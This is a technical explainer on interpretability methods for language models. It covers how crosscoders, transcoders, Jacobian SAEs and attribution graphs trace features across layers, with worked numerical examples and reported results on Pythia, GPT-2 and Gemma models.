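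A shared feature, like a cosine match, doesn't show whether a layer passed the feature on or wrote it again, because the crosscoder learns only from the activations after each layer. Lindsey and colleagues point out that when a feature's decoder vectors grow over several layers, one layer may have created the feature and the next only amplified it. They warn that the crosscoder's simplified causal account probably differs from what the model actually computes.

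Restricting which layers the encoder can read helps show the order of computation. In a "weakly causal" crosscoder, each feature reads from one layer and writes to that layer and all later ones. This version needed three to four times as many features to perform as well as the standard crosscoder. Cross-layer transcoders also predict MLP outputs instead of the residual stream.

### How many layers does a crosscoder feature depend on?

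Long decoder vectors at eight layers show that a feature writes to all eight, but its encoder may still take nearly all its information from one. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, tested this with crosscoders trained on eight middle layers of four models. They set one layer's activation to zero at the encoder's input and measured S_ℓ, the average relative change in the feature's strength. They then calculated its functional coherence:

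Σ_ℓ S_ℓ / max_ℓ S_ℓ

The result is 1 if the feature depends on a single layer and 8 if it depends equally on all eight. For example, if removing one layer changes the feature's strength by 80%, removing either of two others changes it by 40% and the rest have no effect, functional coherence is 1.6 / 0.8 = 2. Standard crosscoders on Pythia-410M averaged about 2, but the same ratio calculated from the lengths of their decoder vectors was above 7.

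Demou and colleagues interpret this as a failure to learn cross-layer features, but a low score doesn't show that a feature is absent from the other layers. If eight layers carry the same information, reading one of them is enough. The inputs that features respond to are more informative than the score. In the paper's examples from Gemma 2 2B, features with high functional coherence responded to things like US states and cities, while those with low coherence responded to digits or closing brackets.

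Demou and colleagues changed the crosscoder in two ways. They built each feature's vectors at different layers from a shared set of components, and during training they hid each layer from the encoder with a probability of 5% but still required the crosscoder to reconstruct it. On Pythia-410M, average functional coherence doubled. The increase is partly built in, because hiding layers directly penalises dependence on a single layer. Better evidence comes from Gemma 2 2B, where GPT-4o mini classified 3,319 of the modified crosscoder's features as semantic, compared with 405 for the standard crosscoder, although they caution that GPT-4o mini isn't always a reliable judge.

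### Predicting the next layer's features

In sparse-to-sparse learning, Kaneko and colleagues give each layer its own dictionary. At layer t, the encoder computes a sparse vector z_t, and the decoder uses it to predict the activation at layer t+1. That layer's encoder then converts this prediction into predicted features ẑ_{t+1}. Training minimises ‖ẑ_{t+1} − z_{t+1}‖², where z_{t+1} is the same encoder's output for the real activation.

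In the first phase of training, each layer learns to predict the next layer's activation using 64 active features. In the second, Kaneko and colleagues reduce the number of active features to 32 and train the layers in reverse order. They train the last layer to reproduce the model's next-token probabilities, freeze it, train the layer before it to predict the frozen layer's features, and continue down to the first layer.

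They measure correspondence with the matrix M = W_enc^(t+1) W_dec^(t). Each entry is the dot product of one feature's decoder vector at layer t with another feature's encoder vector at layer t+1. The Top-5 ratio is the share of a feature's total absolute connection weight that goes to its five strongest successors. They also report R², which measures how well a linear map predicts the next layer's pre-activations from the current layer's. To test whether the features preserve the information the model uses to predict the next token, they replace one layer's activation with the version decoded from the features and measure the change in next-token probabilities (output KL, where 0 means no change).

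Their results for GPT-2 Large were:

| Method | Top-5 ratio | R² | Output KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs | 0.231 | 0.313 | 0.088 |
| Shared encoder | 0.207 | 0.286 | 0.095 |
| Crosscoder | 0.374 | 0.424 | 0.060 |
| Sparse-to-sparse | 0.545 | 0.600 | 0.046 |

The shared encoder uses the same encoder weights at every layer but a separate decoder for each. It did worst on all three measures, so numbering features the same way at every layer doesn't by itself make them correspond. This result doesn't directly apply to the multi-layer SAE, which also shares its decoder across layers.

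Kaneko and colleagues acknowledge that the first two measures overlap with the training objective. When they learned a direct map from one layer's features to the next, without going through the activation, the Top-5 ratio averaged 0.766 over eight models, but R² was only 0.309. Using the current activation as the prediction for the next one gave an R² of 0.323, compared with 0.587 for sparse-to-sparse learning. Concentrated weights are therefore easy to produce, and much of any R² score reflects how little the residual stream changes between layers.

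The Top-5 ratios are also surprisingly high. GPT-2 Large's activations have 1,280 entries, and each dictionary has 20,480 features. If the features were random directions of equal length, the average absolute cosine between them would be about 0.02, which would add up to more than 400 across a dictionary. Five perfect matches would then make up only about 1% of the total, yet even the separate SAEs scored 23%. Trained dictionaries aren't random, but the ranking of the methods is probably more reliable than the values.

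The strongest connections from layer to layer link features into chains. One chain follows a feature for phrases such as "excellent performance" from layer 14 to 17. Elsewhere, a feature for speech splits into one for what was said and one for who said it. In a small test, a language model judged that 72% of 50 features expressed the same concept as their strongest successor. The rate was 48% for SAEs trained to preserve the model's output and 2% for random pairs.

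### What the methods assume and how well they reconstruct

| Method | Assumption about persistence | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer SAE | A feature keeps its direction | The layers at which a feature is active on each token |
| Crosscoder | A feature can change direction but keeps the same profile across layers on every token | Which repeated features can be merged, and how their directions drift |
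| Sparse-to-sparse | A layer's features are predictable from those of the layer before | Candidate splits, mergers and continuations between neighbouring layers |

On the three Pythia models where Lawson and colleagues trained both a multi-layer SAE and separate single-layer SAEs, the multi-layer SAE reconstructed activations about as well as the separate ones. Its FVU was between 0.08 and 0.11 on the Pythia models, but 0.21 on Gemma 2 2B and 0.30 on Llama 3.2 3B.

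Whether a crosscoder does better than separate SAEs depends on what the comparison holds equal. With the same total number of features, the 18-layer crosscoder had a lower loss than 18 separate SAEs, but it needed about twice as much computation to reach the same loss. Demou and colleagues used the same training settings for both methods, which seems to give each single-layer SAE as many features as the crosscoder has for eight layers. In their comparison, the crosscoder did worse than the SAEs on all four models. On Gemma 2 2B, it left 22% of the variance unexplained, compared with 13% for the SAEs and 14% for their modified crosscoder.

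Kaneko and colleagues report an FVU of 0.142 for GPT-2 Large, compared with 0.137 for a control trained on the same schedule to predict activations instead of features. Predicting features therefore reduced accuracy only slightly, but this FVU measures error in predicting the next layer's activation, which is a different task from rebuilding an activation that the encoder has already read.

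## How is the effect of one feature on a later one computed?

The most direct way to measure a feature's effect on a later one is to ablate the earlier feature and see how the later one's strength changes. The result is exact, but each ablation needs its own run of the following layers. If 50 features are active at each of 100 token positions, a single text takes 5,000 runs. Most methods therefore estimate the effects from derivatives, which can be calculated for many features at once, and use ablation to check them.

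### The first-order estimate

Let u_i be the strength of feature i in an earlier SAE, and p_j the pre-activation of feature j in a later one. If p_j changes at a steady rate as u_i changes, then setting u_i to zero changes p_j by

Δp_j ≈ −u_i · ∂p_j/∂u_i

This is a first-order estimate, meaning that it uses the slope at the current activation and ignores any curvature. We can work out the slope in three steps. Raising u_i slightly moves the activation along the decoder vector d_i. The block between the two SAEs turns this into a movement of its output, which we get by multiplying d_i by the block's Jacobian J, the matrix of derivatives of every output entry with respect to every input entry. The later feature's encoder vector e_j then picks out the part of the movement that lies along the direction it reads. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*,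 writes all the slopes between two layers as one matrix:

W = E J D

The columns d_i of D are the earlier SAE's decoder vectors, and the rows e_j of E are the later SAE's encoder vectors. The edge from feature i to feature j is the entry W_ji = e_j · (J d_i). Cosine matching compares the decoder vectors of two features, whereas an edge compares the earlier feature's decoder vector, after the block has acted on it, with the later feature's encoder vector.

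For example, take activations with two entries and a block that adds half the square of the first entry to the second:

f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁, x₂ + ½x₁²)

The rows of its Jacobian are (1, 0) and (x₁, 1). Suppose the activation is (2, 1), and the earlier feature has decoder vector (0.6, 0.8) and strength 0.5. Then J d = (0.6, 2 × 0.6 + 0.8) = (0.6, 2.0). If a later feature A has encoder vector (0, 1) and no bias, the edge is 2.0, and we predict that ablating the earlier feature will lower A's pre-activation by 0.5 × 2.0 = 1.0. The ablation actually changes the input to (1.7, 0.6), and A's pre-activation falls from 3 to 2.045, a drop of 0.955.

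The estimate is worse for larger interventions. If the earlier feature had strength 2 at the same activation, we would predict a drop of 4, but the real drop would be 3.28. Making the intervention four times as large makes the error 16 times as large (0.72 instead of 0.045).

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) tested first-order estimates of how ablating single features changes a model's output. Across four pairs of models and SAEs, the estimates had the right sign in 91–97% of the ablations that had any effect. Predictions from linear classifiers trained on feature activity had the right sign in only 17–35%, so a feature's correlation with a behaviour is a poor predictor of the effect of removing it.

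### Sparse feature circuits

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used such estimates to find the features behind a particular behaviour. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream at every layer of Pythia-70M, and wrote each activation as

h = Σ_i z_i d_i + b_dec + ε

Here ε is the reconstruction error, the part of h that the SAE failed to rebuild. Because the equation is exact, replacing h with the right-hand side leaves the model's output unchanged, and the features become part of the model's computation. Each feature at each token position is a node in a graph, and each ε is an error node. An error node has no label and can carry a lot of unrelated information.

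Marks and colleagues hold ε constant when they differentiate with respect to a feature. Because ε is defined as h minus the reconstruction, it would otherwise exactly cancel any change the feature made to the reconstruction, and the feature would appear to have no effect.

Their main test was subject-verb agreement. They gave the model pairs of texts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and measured its preference m for "are" over "is". A node's indirect effect is the change in m when the model reads the first text but the node takes the value it has on the second. A first-order estimate of this effect, called attribution patching, needs only two forward passes and one backward pass to cover all the nodes. The estimates were generally accurate, but too low for the first MLP block and the early residual stream.

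Marks and colleagues therefore used integrated gradients, which average the slope at several points (they used ten) between the node's two values. In the two-dimensional example with strength 2, the slope falls from 2.0 to 1.28 as the feature's strength goes to zero. The average over the whole path is 1.64, and multiplying this by the strength of 2 gives the exact drop of 3.28.

An edge's score is the change in the earlier node multiplied by the later node's sensitivity to the earlier node and by m's sensitivity to the later node. An edge between two successive residual streams needs a correction, because part of its effect passes through the attention and MLP nodes in between. Subtracting this part avoids counting it twice. The circuit consists of the nodes and edges whose scores exceed chosen thresholds.

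To test a circuit C, they set every node outside it to its average value over the dataset and calculate

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where M is the full model and ∅ is the model with every node set to its average. If m is 4 for the full model, 1 with all nodes averaged and 3.1 for the circuit, faithfulness is 0.7. Completeness is the same score for everything outside the circuit, and should be close to 0. A circuit can be faithful without being complete if the model has a second route to the same answer.

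Averaged over four sentence types, circuits of fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. Ablating a few of a circuit's features destroyed performance on the task. These scores leave out the first two layers, where nodes tend to respond to specific words that may not recur in the test sentences. Performance also dropped severely when Marks and colleagues removed the circuits' error nodes in the residual stream.

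They examined one circuit by hand, for sentences like "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb has to agree with "athlete". Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, and others detect the start of the relative clause. The model then moves the subject's number to the last word of the clause, where further features promote the matching verb form. This account is plausible, but to be small enough to annotate, the circuit was limited to 86 nodes, and its faithfulness was only 0.21, so it left out most of the behaviour.

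The comparison with neurons was also less favourable to SAEs than it first appeared. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier work used the entries of the MLP block's output as its neurons. On Llama 3.1 8B, circuits made from the neurons inside the block were about 100 times smaller than circuits made from those outputs. They also replaced integrated gradients with RelP, which treats the model's nonlinear operations as fixed multipliers and needs one backward pass instead of ten. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness on the same task. So a small circuit is not good evidence that SAE features are the model's real units.

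### Separating the input from the weights

Edges between SAE features on either side of an MLP block depend on the text, because the block's Jacobian does. In the two-dimensional example, the edge to feature A is 0.6x₁ + 0.8, which is 2.0 when x₁ is 2 and −0.4 when x₁ is −2. The same earlier feature can therefore raise A in one text and lower it in another.

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the problem with a feature for Polish surnames. An ablation might show that the feature activates a later one in a particular text, but not whether Polish surnames always do this or whether English surnames would too. Averaging over many texts gives a general tendency but hides what mattered in each one.

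Their solution was to replace the MLP block with a transcoder, which has the same encoder and decoder as a ReLU SAE but learns to predict the block's output from its input x. If TC(x) is the transcoder's prediction, the training loss is

L = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σ_i z_i

An active transcoder feature adds z_i d_i to the residual stream. A transcoder at a later layer reads the stream, which is a sum of earlier outputs, so feature i's direct contribution to the pre-activation of feature j is

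z_i · (d_i · e_j)

Only z_i, the strength of the earlier feature i, depends on the text, because the dot product is fixed once training ends. If the dot product is 0.4, the contribution is 1.2 in a text where feature i has strength 3 and 0.4 in a text where it has strength 1. The transcoder is still nonlinear, but the nonlinearity acts when z_i is calculated, before feature i writes to the stream. Effects that pass through a transcoder feature at a layer in between count as separate edges.

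Dunefsky and colleagues build a circuit by starting from one feature, finding its largest contributors, and repeating the search for each of those. Contributions from other token positions pass through attention heads. Computing these contributions involves an extra matrix and the head's attention weight, which they take as given.

Researchers can also use the fixed weights to find out what a feature does without running the model on any text. The dot product of a feature's encoder vector with each token's embedding shows which tokens would directly activate the feature. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggested that it responds to Eastern European, mainly Polish, surnames.

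In models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders did at least as well as SAEs on sparsity and on preserving the model's loss. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, researchers found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features. But a transcoder only approximates the MLP block. Its edges describe the transcoder exactly, but they describe the original model only to the extent that the two compute their outputs in the same way.

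A large fixed weight can also be irrelevant in practice if the two features are never active together. One proposed correction adjusts each weight according to how often its features are active on the same tokens. *Circuit Insights* (2025) notes that the corrected weights can differ greatly from the original ones and depend on the dataset, so the correction loses part of the advantage of using weights alone.

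### Training for fewer connections

SAEs and transcoders limit how many features are active, but not how many earlier features each one depends on. A feature with thousands of small inputs is hard to explain even if every input has a clear label. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs to have fewer large edges. They trained one SAE on an MLP block's input x and another on its output y, with the loss

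L = ‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + (λ/k²) Σ_ij |W_ji|

Here W contains the edges from the first SAE's features to the second's, across the MLP block. With 32,000 features on each side and 1,000 tokens in a batch, it would have about a trillion entries. But a TopK rule leaves only k features active on each side, so with k = 32 there are 1,024 edges to compute per token. Farnik and colleagues also derived a formula for these edges that avoids a separate backward pass for each output feature. On Pythia-70M, training a pair of SAEs with the new term took 72 minutes, about 6 minutes longer than training two ordinary SAEs at 33 minutes each.

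At moderate values of λ, the SAEs had far fewer large edges and reconstructed activations only slightly worse. When λ was too high, almost all the damage was in the output SAE. Farnik and colleagues also compared Pythia-410M with a copy whose weights they had reset to random values. The trained model had sparser edges, and the penalty had a larger effect on it, which suggests that the method picks up structure the model learned.

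A feature could have a large effect on a later one despite a small derivative, if the later feature responds only to big changes. To test for this, Farnik and colleagues lowered the strength of input features by 1, when the median strength was 2.5. In 97.7% of 10 million pairs, the derivative predicted the size of the output feature's change almost exactly. However, the pairs included only features that were already active. Many of the edge weights were also close to zero, so some of the agreement probably comes from pairs where the output feature barely changed.

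Jacobian SAEs cover one MLP block at a time, and their edges still vary with the text. Sparsely connected cross-layer transcoders go further. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), features read from one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The sparsely connected version also learns a mask M, with a 0 or 1 for every pair of features, and calculates each pre-activation from the permitted connections only. Leaving out biases and some details of how features write to several layers,

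p_j = Σ_i M_ji V_ji z_i

where V_ji is the fixed weight between the two features. A penalty during training pushes most of the mask to 0. Two features are then either connected in every text or never connected, and nobody has to choose a threshold for ignoring small edges.

This method computes later features only from earlier features, not from the true residual stream, so reconstruction errors build up from layer to layer. It also takes its attention weights from the original model without explaining them. Memory is another obstacle, because a mask between two dictionaries of 32,768 features has more than a billion entries, and the number of layer pairs grows with the square of the model's depth. In early experiments on Pythia-70M, many features stopped activating during training, so it is too soon to tell how well the method works.

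The connections between ordinary SAEs can be made sparser. *SCALAR* (2025) compared SAEs on neighbouring layers of a toy language model and found that standard TopK SAEs had the least sparse connections. Connections were sparser between Jacobian SAEs and between "staircase" SAEs, whose later layers can reuse features from earlier layers. But staircase SAEs have more possible connections, so they scored worse on an absolute measure of sparsity.

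### When the set of active features changes

An edge predicts a change in a feature's pre-activation, but the activation rule determines which features are active. Most calculations assume that an intervention doesn't change which features are active. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026), for example, states that its transcoder attributions hold for the features that TopK selected on the original input. Li tested this assumption and found that it usually fails.

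To see why, suppose the later SAE in the two-dimensional example uses TopK with k = 1, and has a second feature B with encoder vector (1, 0) and a bias of 0.4. Before the ablation, A has a pre-activation of 3 and B has 2.4, so only A is active. The edges predict that A will fall to 2.0 and B to 2.1. B should therefore replace A, but a standard attribution graph keeps A active and B at zero. Li's alternative, the margin graph, adds the predicted changes to all the pre-activations and then applies TopK again:

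| | Strength of A | Strength of B |
|---|---|---|
| Before ablation | 3 | 0 |
| Standard graph's prediction | 2.0 | 0 |
| Margin graph's prediction | 0 | 2.1 |
| Exact result | 0 | 2.1 |

A feature's margin is the distance its pre-activation must move, with the other pre-activations held fixed, for the feature to become active or inactive. On five public pairs of TopK SAEs for neighbouring layers of Pythia models, zeroing one feature changed the next layer's set of active features in 74–89% of cases. When the set changed, the features that entered or left it accounted for 73–84% of the squared change in strengths, on average. Reducing a feature's strength by a tenth changed the set in only 19–25% of cases.

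Li measured each graph's error relative to the size of the true change in strengths, so predicting no change at all scores 1. Some of the median errors after zeroing one feature were:

| SAE pair | Standard graph | Margin graph |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, layers 3 and 4, TopK | 0.739 | 0.121 |
| Pythia-160M, layers 6 and 7, TopK | 0.774 | 0.032 |
| Pythia-70M-deduped, layers 3 and 4, TopK | 0.794 | 0.128 |
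| Pythia-70M-deduped, layers 3 and 4, ReLU | 0.075 | 0.022 |

On the TopK pairs, the standard graph was only slightly better than predicting no change. The margin graph uses the same slopes, so most of the standard graph's error comes from keeping the old active set rather than from curvature in the model. This fits the nearly linear responses Farnik and colleagues found among active features.

ReLU SAEs largely avoid the problem. Ablations moved at least one ReLU feature across zero in 69% of cases, but the features that crossed accounted for only 5% of the squared change. This is because a ReLU feature grows gradually from zero, whereas a TopK feature jumps from zero to roughly the cutoff. JumpReLU features also jump, so they may have the same problem, but Li didn't measure any. The ReLU pair left more variance unexplained than the TopK pair for the same model and layers (17% and 22%, compared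 with 13% and 16%), so more predictable edges may come with less accurate reconstructions.

The margin graph is sometimes less accurate or slower than the alternatives. When Li ablated all 16 active features at a position of the main Pythia-70M pair, the margin graph's error was 0.670, slightly worse than the standard graph's 0.631. Integrated gradients followed by a new TopK selection had an error of at most 0.124. For a single step between neighbouring layers, rerunning the block gives the exact effect and can be faster. On an Nvidia A100 processor, the margin graph took 10.3 milliseconds for 48 interventions, and rerunning the block took 2.9 milliseconds.

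Better predictions of feature strengths didn't lead to better predictions of the model's output. Li put each graph's predicted strengths back into Pythia-70M at layer 4, kept the reconstruction error from before the intervention, and measured the model's preference for the correct verb form. Over 4,893 interventions, the average error was 0.285 logits for the margin graph and 0.146 for the standard graph. The margin graph's error was also higher than the 0.237 logits that would have come from predicting no change.

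The two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Let the decoder vectors of A and B be (0, 1) and (1, 0). Before the ablation, the block's output is (2, 3) and its reconstruction is (0, 3), so the reconstruction error is (2, 0). After the ablation, the true output is (1.7, 2.045). The standard graph's strengths plus the old error give (2, 2), which is close to the true output. The margin graph's strengths are exactly right, but adding the old error to them gives (4.1, 0). When B replaces A, the reconstruction changes much more than the output does, so the error must change in the opposite direction to compensate, and keeping the old error leaves out that change.

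The same thing happened in the public TopK SAEs. The decoded change from features that entered or left had a median size 1.25 to 1.72 times that of the model's own activation change. This also causes errors when a trace spans several layers. Li predicted the effect of an intervention two blocks later by decoding the predicted feature strengths at the layer in between. The error was 0.884 with the standard graph and 0.999 with the margin graph. Following the change through both blocks in the residual stream, without converting it to features in between, reduced the error to 0.053.

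The cutoff also affects comparisons between SAEs trained from different random seeds. Li trained several pairs of SAEs on layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, and wrote each encoder and decoder vector from one run as a combination of a few vectors from another. If these combinations were exact, they would convert one run's matrix W into the other's. On the features active in the first run, the converted edges reproduced 85% of the squared size of the originals when Li kept all the second run's features, and 47% when Li kept only the active ones.

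Most of the loss came from features just below the cutoff. Adding back the tenth of inactive features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the loss, while adding back a random tenth recovered 11%. Two runs can therefore encode similar connections and still produce graphs with different nodes. Matching features one to one also understates how similar the connections are. It reproduced only 22% of the whole matrix's squared size, compared with 57% for combinations of several features.

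## How is a whole prediction traced?

An edge links one feature to another, but a prediction can depend on thousands of features at many layers and token positions. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), combined the edges for a single prompt into an attribution graph, which runs from the input tokens to the predicted token. The researchers built on the transcoder circuits of Dunefsky and colleagues, but used a different kind of transcoder, added error nodes and simplified the graph in a new way. They traced predictions in an 18-layer research model and in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model.

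### Cross-layer transcoders

Transcoders trained separately for each layer often learn the same feature many times. One reason is that activation vectors grow longer with depth in many models, including Gemma 2 2B. After layer normalisation, older information fades relative to newer information unless later layers amplify it. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the model completes with "Denmark", the graph built from per-layer transcoders had a path of length seven made up only of Copenhagen features.

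A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can replace such a chain with one feature. Each feature has one encoder vector, for the layer where it reads, and a separate decoder vector for the MLP output of that layer and of every later layer:

z_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} W_dec^{k→ℓ} z_k

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream activation that feeds the MLP block at layer ℓ, and ŷ_ℓ is the CLT's prediction of the block's output y_ℓ. In a five-layer model, a feature at layer 3 has three decoder vectors, one each for layers 3, 4 and 5. The prediction for layer 5 sums contributions from the features of all five layers.

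All the layers train together, with the loss

L = Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖² + λ Σ_i tanh(c ‖D_i‖ z_i)

The first term is the squared error over all MLP outputs. The second is a sparsity penalty over the features of all layers, where D_i is feature i's decoder vectors joined end to end. The tanh function is nearly linear for small inputs and levels off at 1 for large ones, and c controls how soon it levels off. Every strongly active feature therefore adds about λ to the loss, so the penalty roughly counts active features.

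Unlike the crosscoder's penalty, this one is smaller when features are merged. For a feature of strength 1 that writes a vector of length 1 at each of four layers, ‖D_i‖ is √4 = 2. With c = 1, the merged feature adds 0.96λ to the loss, while four separate features, one per layer, add 3.05λ.

For the Copenhagen prompt, the CLT reduced the chain to features at layer 1 and cut the average input-to-output path from 3.7 steps to 2.3. But the shorter graph omits an interaction found in the per-layer graph, where Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature and the two groups then reinforced each other over several layers. If the original model also works this way, the CLT graph misrepresents it.

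Attribution graphs can be built with per-layer transcoders instead of a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used per-layer transcoders to trace Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. CLTs are generally sparser for the same reconstruction error, but they take more computation to train and more memory to run.

### The replacement model and its local version

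The replacement model is the original model with all the MLP outputs replaced by the CLT's predictions. Its attention blocks work as before. Errors build up because later features read activations that earlier predictions have already distorted. The best replacement model for the 18-layer model matched the original's top prediction on only about half of the test prompts.

Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a more accurate version, the local replacement model, for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention weights and its normalisation denominators, the numbers by which layer normalisation divides each activation. They also record the reconstruction error y_ℓ − ŷ_ℓ at every layer and token position. The local replacement model keeps the recorded weights and denominators fixed and adds each error back where it occurred, so its activations and logits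 match the original model's exactly.

The added errors guarantee this match, so it doesn't show that the two models work in the same way. Take an MLP block that squares its input x. If x is 2 on our prompt, the block outputs 4. A transcoder with one feature of strength x and a decoder weight of 1.5 predicts 3, and the recorded error of 1 brings the total to 4. When we raise x to 3, the real block outputs 9, but the local replacement model outputs 4.5 + 1 = 5.5. Even a transcoder that always predicts 0 would match on the original prompt, with a recorded error of 4. Researchers have to perturb both models and compare the results to find out whether the mechanisms agree.

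### Nodes and edges

Fixing the attention weights and normalisation denominators makes each feature's pre-activation a linear function of the strengths of earlier features. An attention head's output is then a weighted sum with constant weights, normalisation is division by a constant, and the CLT features replace the MLP blocks. The only nonlinear step left is each feature's activation threshold.

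The graph has an embedding node for each token in the prompt, a feature node for each active feature at each position, and an error node for each layer and position. It also has output nodes for the logits of possible next tokens. Error nodes feed into later nodes but have no inputs, so a path traced back to one stops there.

The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

A_{s→t} = z_s Σ_{ℓ_s ≤ ℓ < ℓ_t} e_t · (J_ℓ d_s^ℓ)

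Here ℓ_s and ℓ_t are the layers where the source and target features read the residual stream, d_s^ℓ is the source's decoder vector for layer ℓ, and e_t is the target's encoder vector. The matrix J_ℓ converts a change in the residual stream at layer ℓ and the source's position into the resulting change at the target's layer and position, with all MLP outputs held fixed. It sums over every route between the two places. At each layer, a route either stays in the residual stream or passes through an attention head, which multiplies the vector by its attention weight and a fixed matrix.

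For example, suppose a feature at layer 3 has strength 2, and a target feature at layer 6 reads from the same token position. If we ignore normalisation and attention, the edge weight is the source's strength times the sum of the dot products of the target's encoder vector with the source's decoder vectors for layers 3, 4 and 5. If these dot products are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the edge weight is 2 × (0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 1.2.

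If the target is at a later token than the source, information can reach it only through attention. Suppose a layer-4 head gives the source's position a weight of 0.5, and the head's matrix turns the source's layer-3 decoder vector into one whose dot product with the target's encoder vector is 0.8. If this is the only route, the edge is 2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8. The graph shows this transfer but not why the head attended to the source.

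Edges from embedding and error nodes follow the same formula, except that each contributes a single fixed vector. The CLT has no bias terms, so the edges into a feature add up exactly to its pre-activation:

p_t = Σ_s A_{s→t}

This sum fully accounts for the feature's value on the prompt. It doesn't determine the effect of a large intervention, because that may switch other features on or off.

One backward pass from a target gives all its incoming edges, so the number of passes grows with the number of active features. For longer prompts, the researchers start from the output and compute edges for the most influential features first.

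### Pruning the graph

With about a hundred active features per token position, even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Dunefsky and colleagues kept only the N strongest paths at each length, which can discard a feature whose influence is spread over many weak paths. Ameisen and colleagues instead score each node by its total influence on the output over all paths.

They take the absolute value of every edge and divide by the total for the receiving node, so that each node's inputs add up to 1. If Â is the matrix of these shares, the influence of one node on another is the corresponding entry of

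B = Â + Â² + Â³ + … = (I − Â)⁻¹ − I

Â contains the one-step paths, Â² the two-step paths, and so on. When the graph has several output nodes, each counts in proportion to its token's probability.

Suppose a feature F adds 3 to a logit and an error node R₂ subtracts 1. F gets 1.5 of its pre-activation from an embedding E and 1 from another error node, R₁. The shares are:

| Node | Calculation | Influence on the logit |
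|---|---|---|
| Feature F | 3 / 4 | 0.75 |
| Embedding E | 0.75 × 1.5 / 2.5 | 0.45 |
| Error node R₁ | 0.75 × 1 / 2.5 | 0.30 |
| Error node R₂ | 1 / 4 | 0.25 |

R₂ lowers the logit but still has an influence of 0.25, because influence doesn't depend on the sign of an effect. A node can therefore rank highly even if its positive and negative effects cancel out.

By default, the algorithm keeps the most influential nodes that together account for 80% of the total influence. It then scores each remaining edge by its share of the receiving node's input, multiplied by that node's influence, and keeps the highest-scoring edges that make up about 98% of the total score. This typically leaves about one node in 10 and one edge in 500, and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) uses a similar rule but first limits the graph to 4,096 features, then keeps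 80% of node influence and 95% of edge influence.

The thresholds are arbitrary, and Ameisen and colleagues chose them by hand to keep graphs readable. For a prompt that ends in "(IA", which the model completes with "SG", they found:

| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness measures how much of the important nodes' input the graph explains. In this table, removed nodes count as errors. Many graphs are larger than this one, with hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges even after pruning.

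### Tracing an acronym

Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model completed it with "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model couldn't have memorised its acronym.

To read the graph, the researchers grouped features with similar roles into "supernodes". For example, three features were active on the word "Digital", each responding to it in different cases and contexts. The researchers treated them as one because only the first letter matters in this prompt and all three had positive edges to the same later features.

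The main paths start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Attention heads carry information from each word to the end of the prompt, where it activates features for saying the word's first letter in its position in the acronym. The researchers give these features labels such as "say D_" and "say _A". The letter features activate a "say DAG" feature, which raises the logit for "DAG". Some of the influence of "Analytics" also passes through an intermediate "say DA_" group. In this path, the features that combine the letters are at layer 13 or later.

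Each group of features also has a direct edge to the output. This edge represents information that attention heads carry there without using further MLP features. Two other groups raise the logit for "DAG". One responds when the text is inside an acronym, and the other responds to an N at the start of an acronym. When the researchers suppressed the features for each word, the corresponding letter features weakened, as expected from the graph.

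The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph, although it is part of the name. Its initial is already in the prompt, so the model doesn't need to produce it again. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects which tokens the attention heads attend to. The graph can't show whether this is right, because it treats the attention weights as fixed.

A graph for the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" shows how separate paths can combine. The words "plays" and "sport" activate features that raise the logits of several sports. Michael Jordan's name activates basketball features, which raise the logit for "basketball" and lower the one for "football". The model gives "basketball" a probability of 65%.

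These graphs leave out inactive features, even when a feature's absence affects the answer. Suppose a feature for refusing to answer is normally active, but a familiar name switches it off. The graph for a prompt with that name won't contain the refusal feature or the edges that suppressed it. Researchers can find such a feature by comparing the prompt with a similar one where the feature is active.

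### Measuring how much a graph explains

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph's influence comes from error nodes. One of them, the replacement score, is the share of influence that starts at the input tokens and reaches the output only through features. In the small graph above, it is 0.45, the influence of E.

The completeness score takes the share of each node's input that doesn't come from errors, then averages these shares, weighted by each node's influence. The output node itself has a weight of 1. In the example, the error-free shares are 0.75 for the output and 0.6 for F, so completeness is

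(1 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.6) / (1 + 0.75) ≈ 0.69

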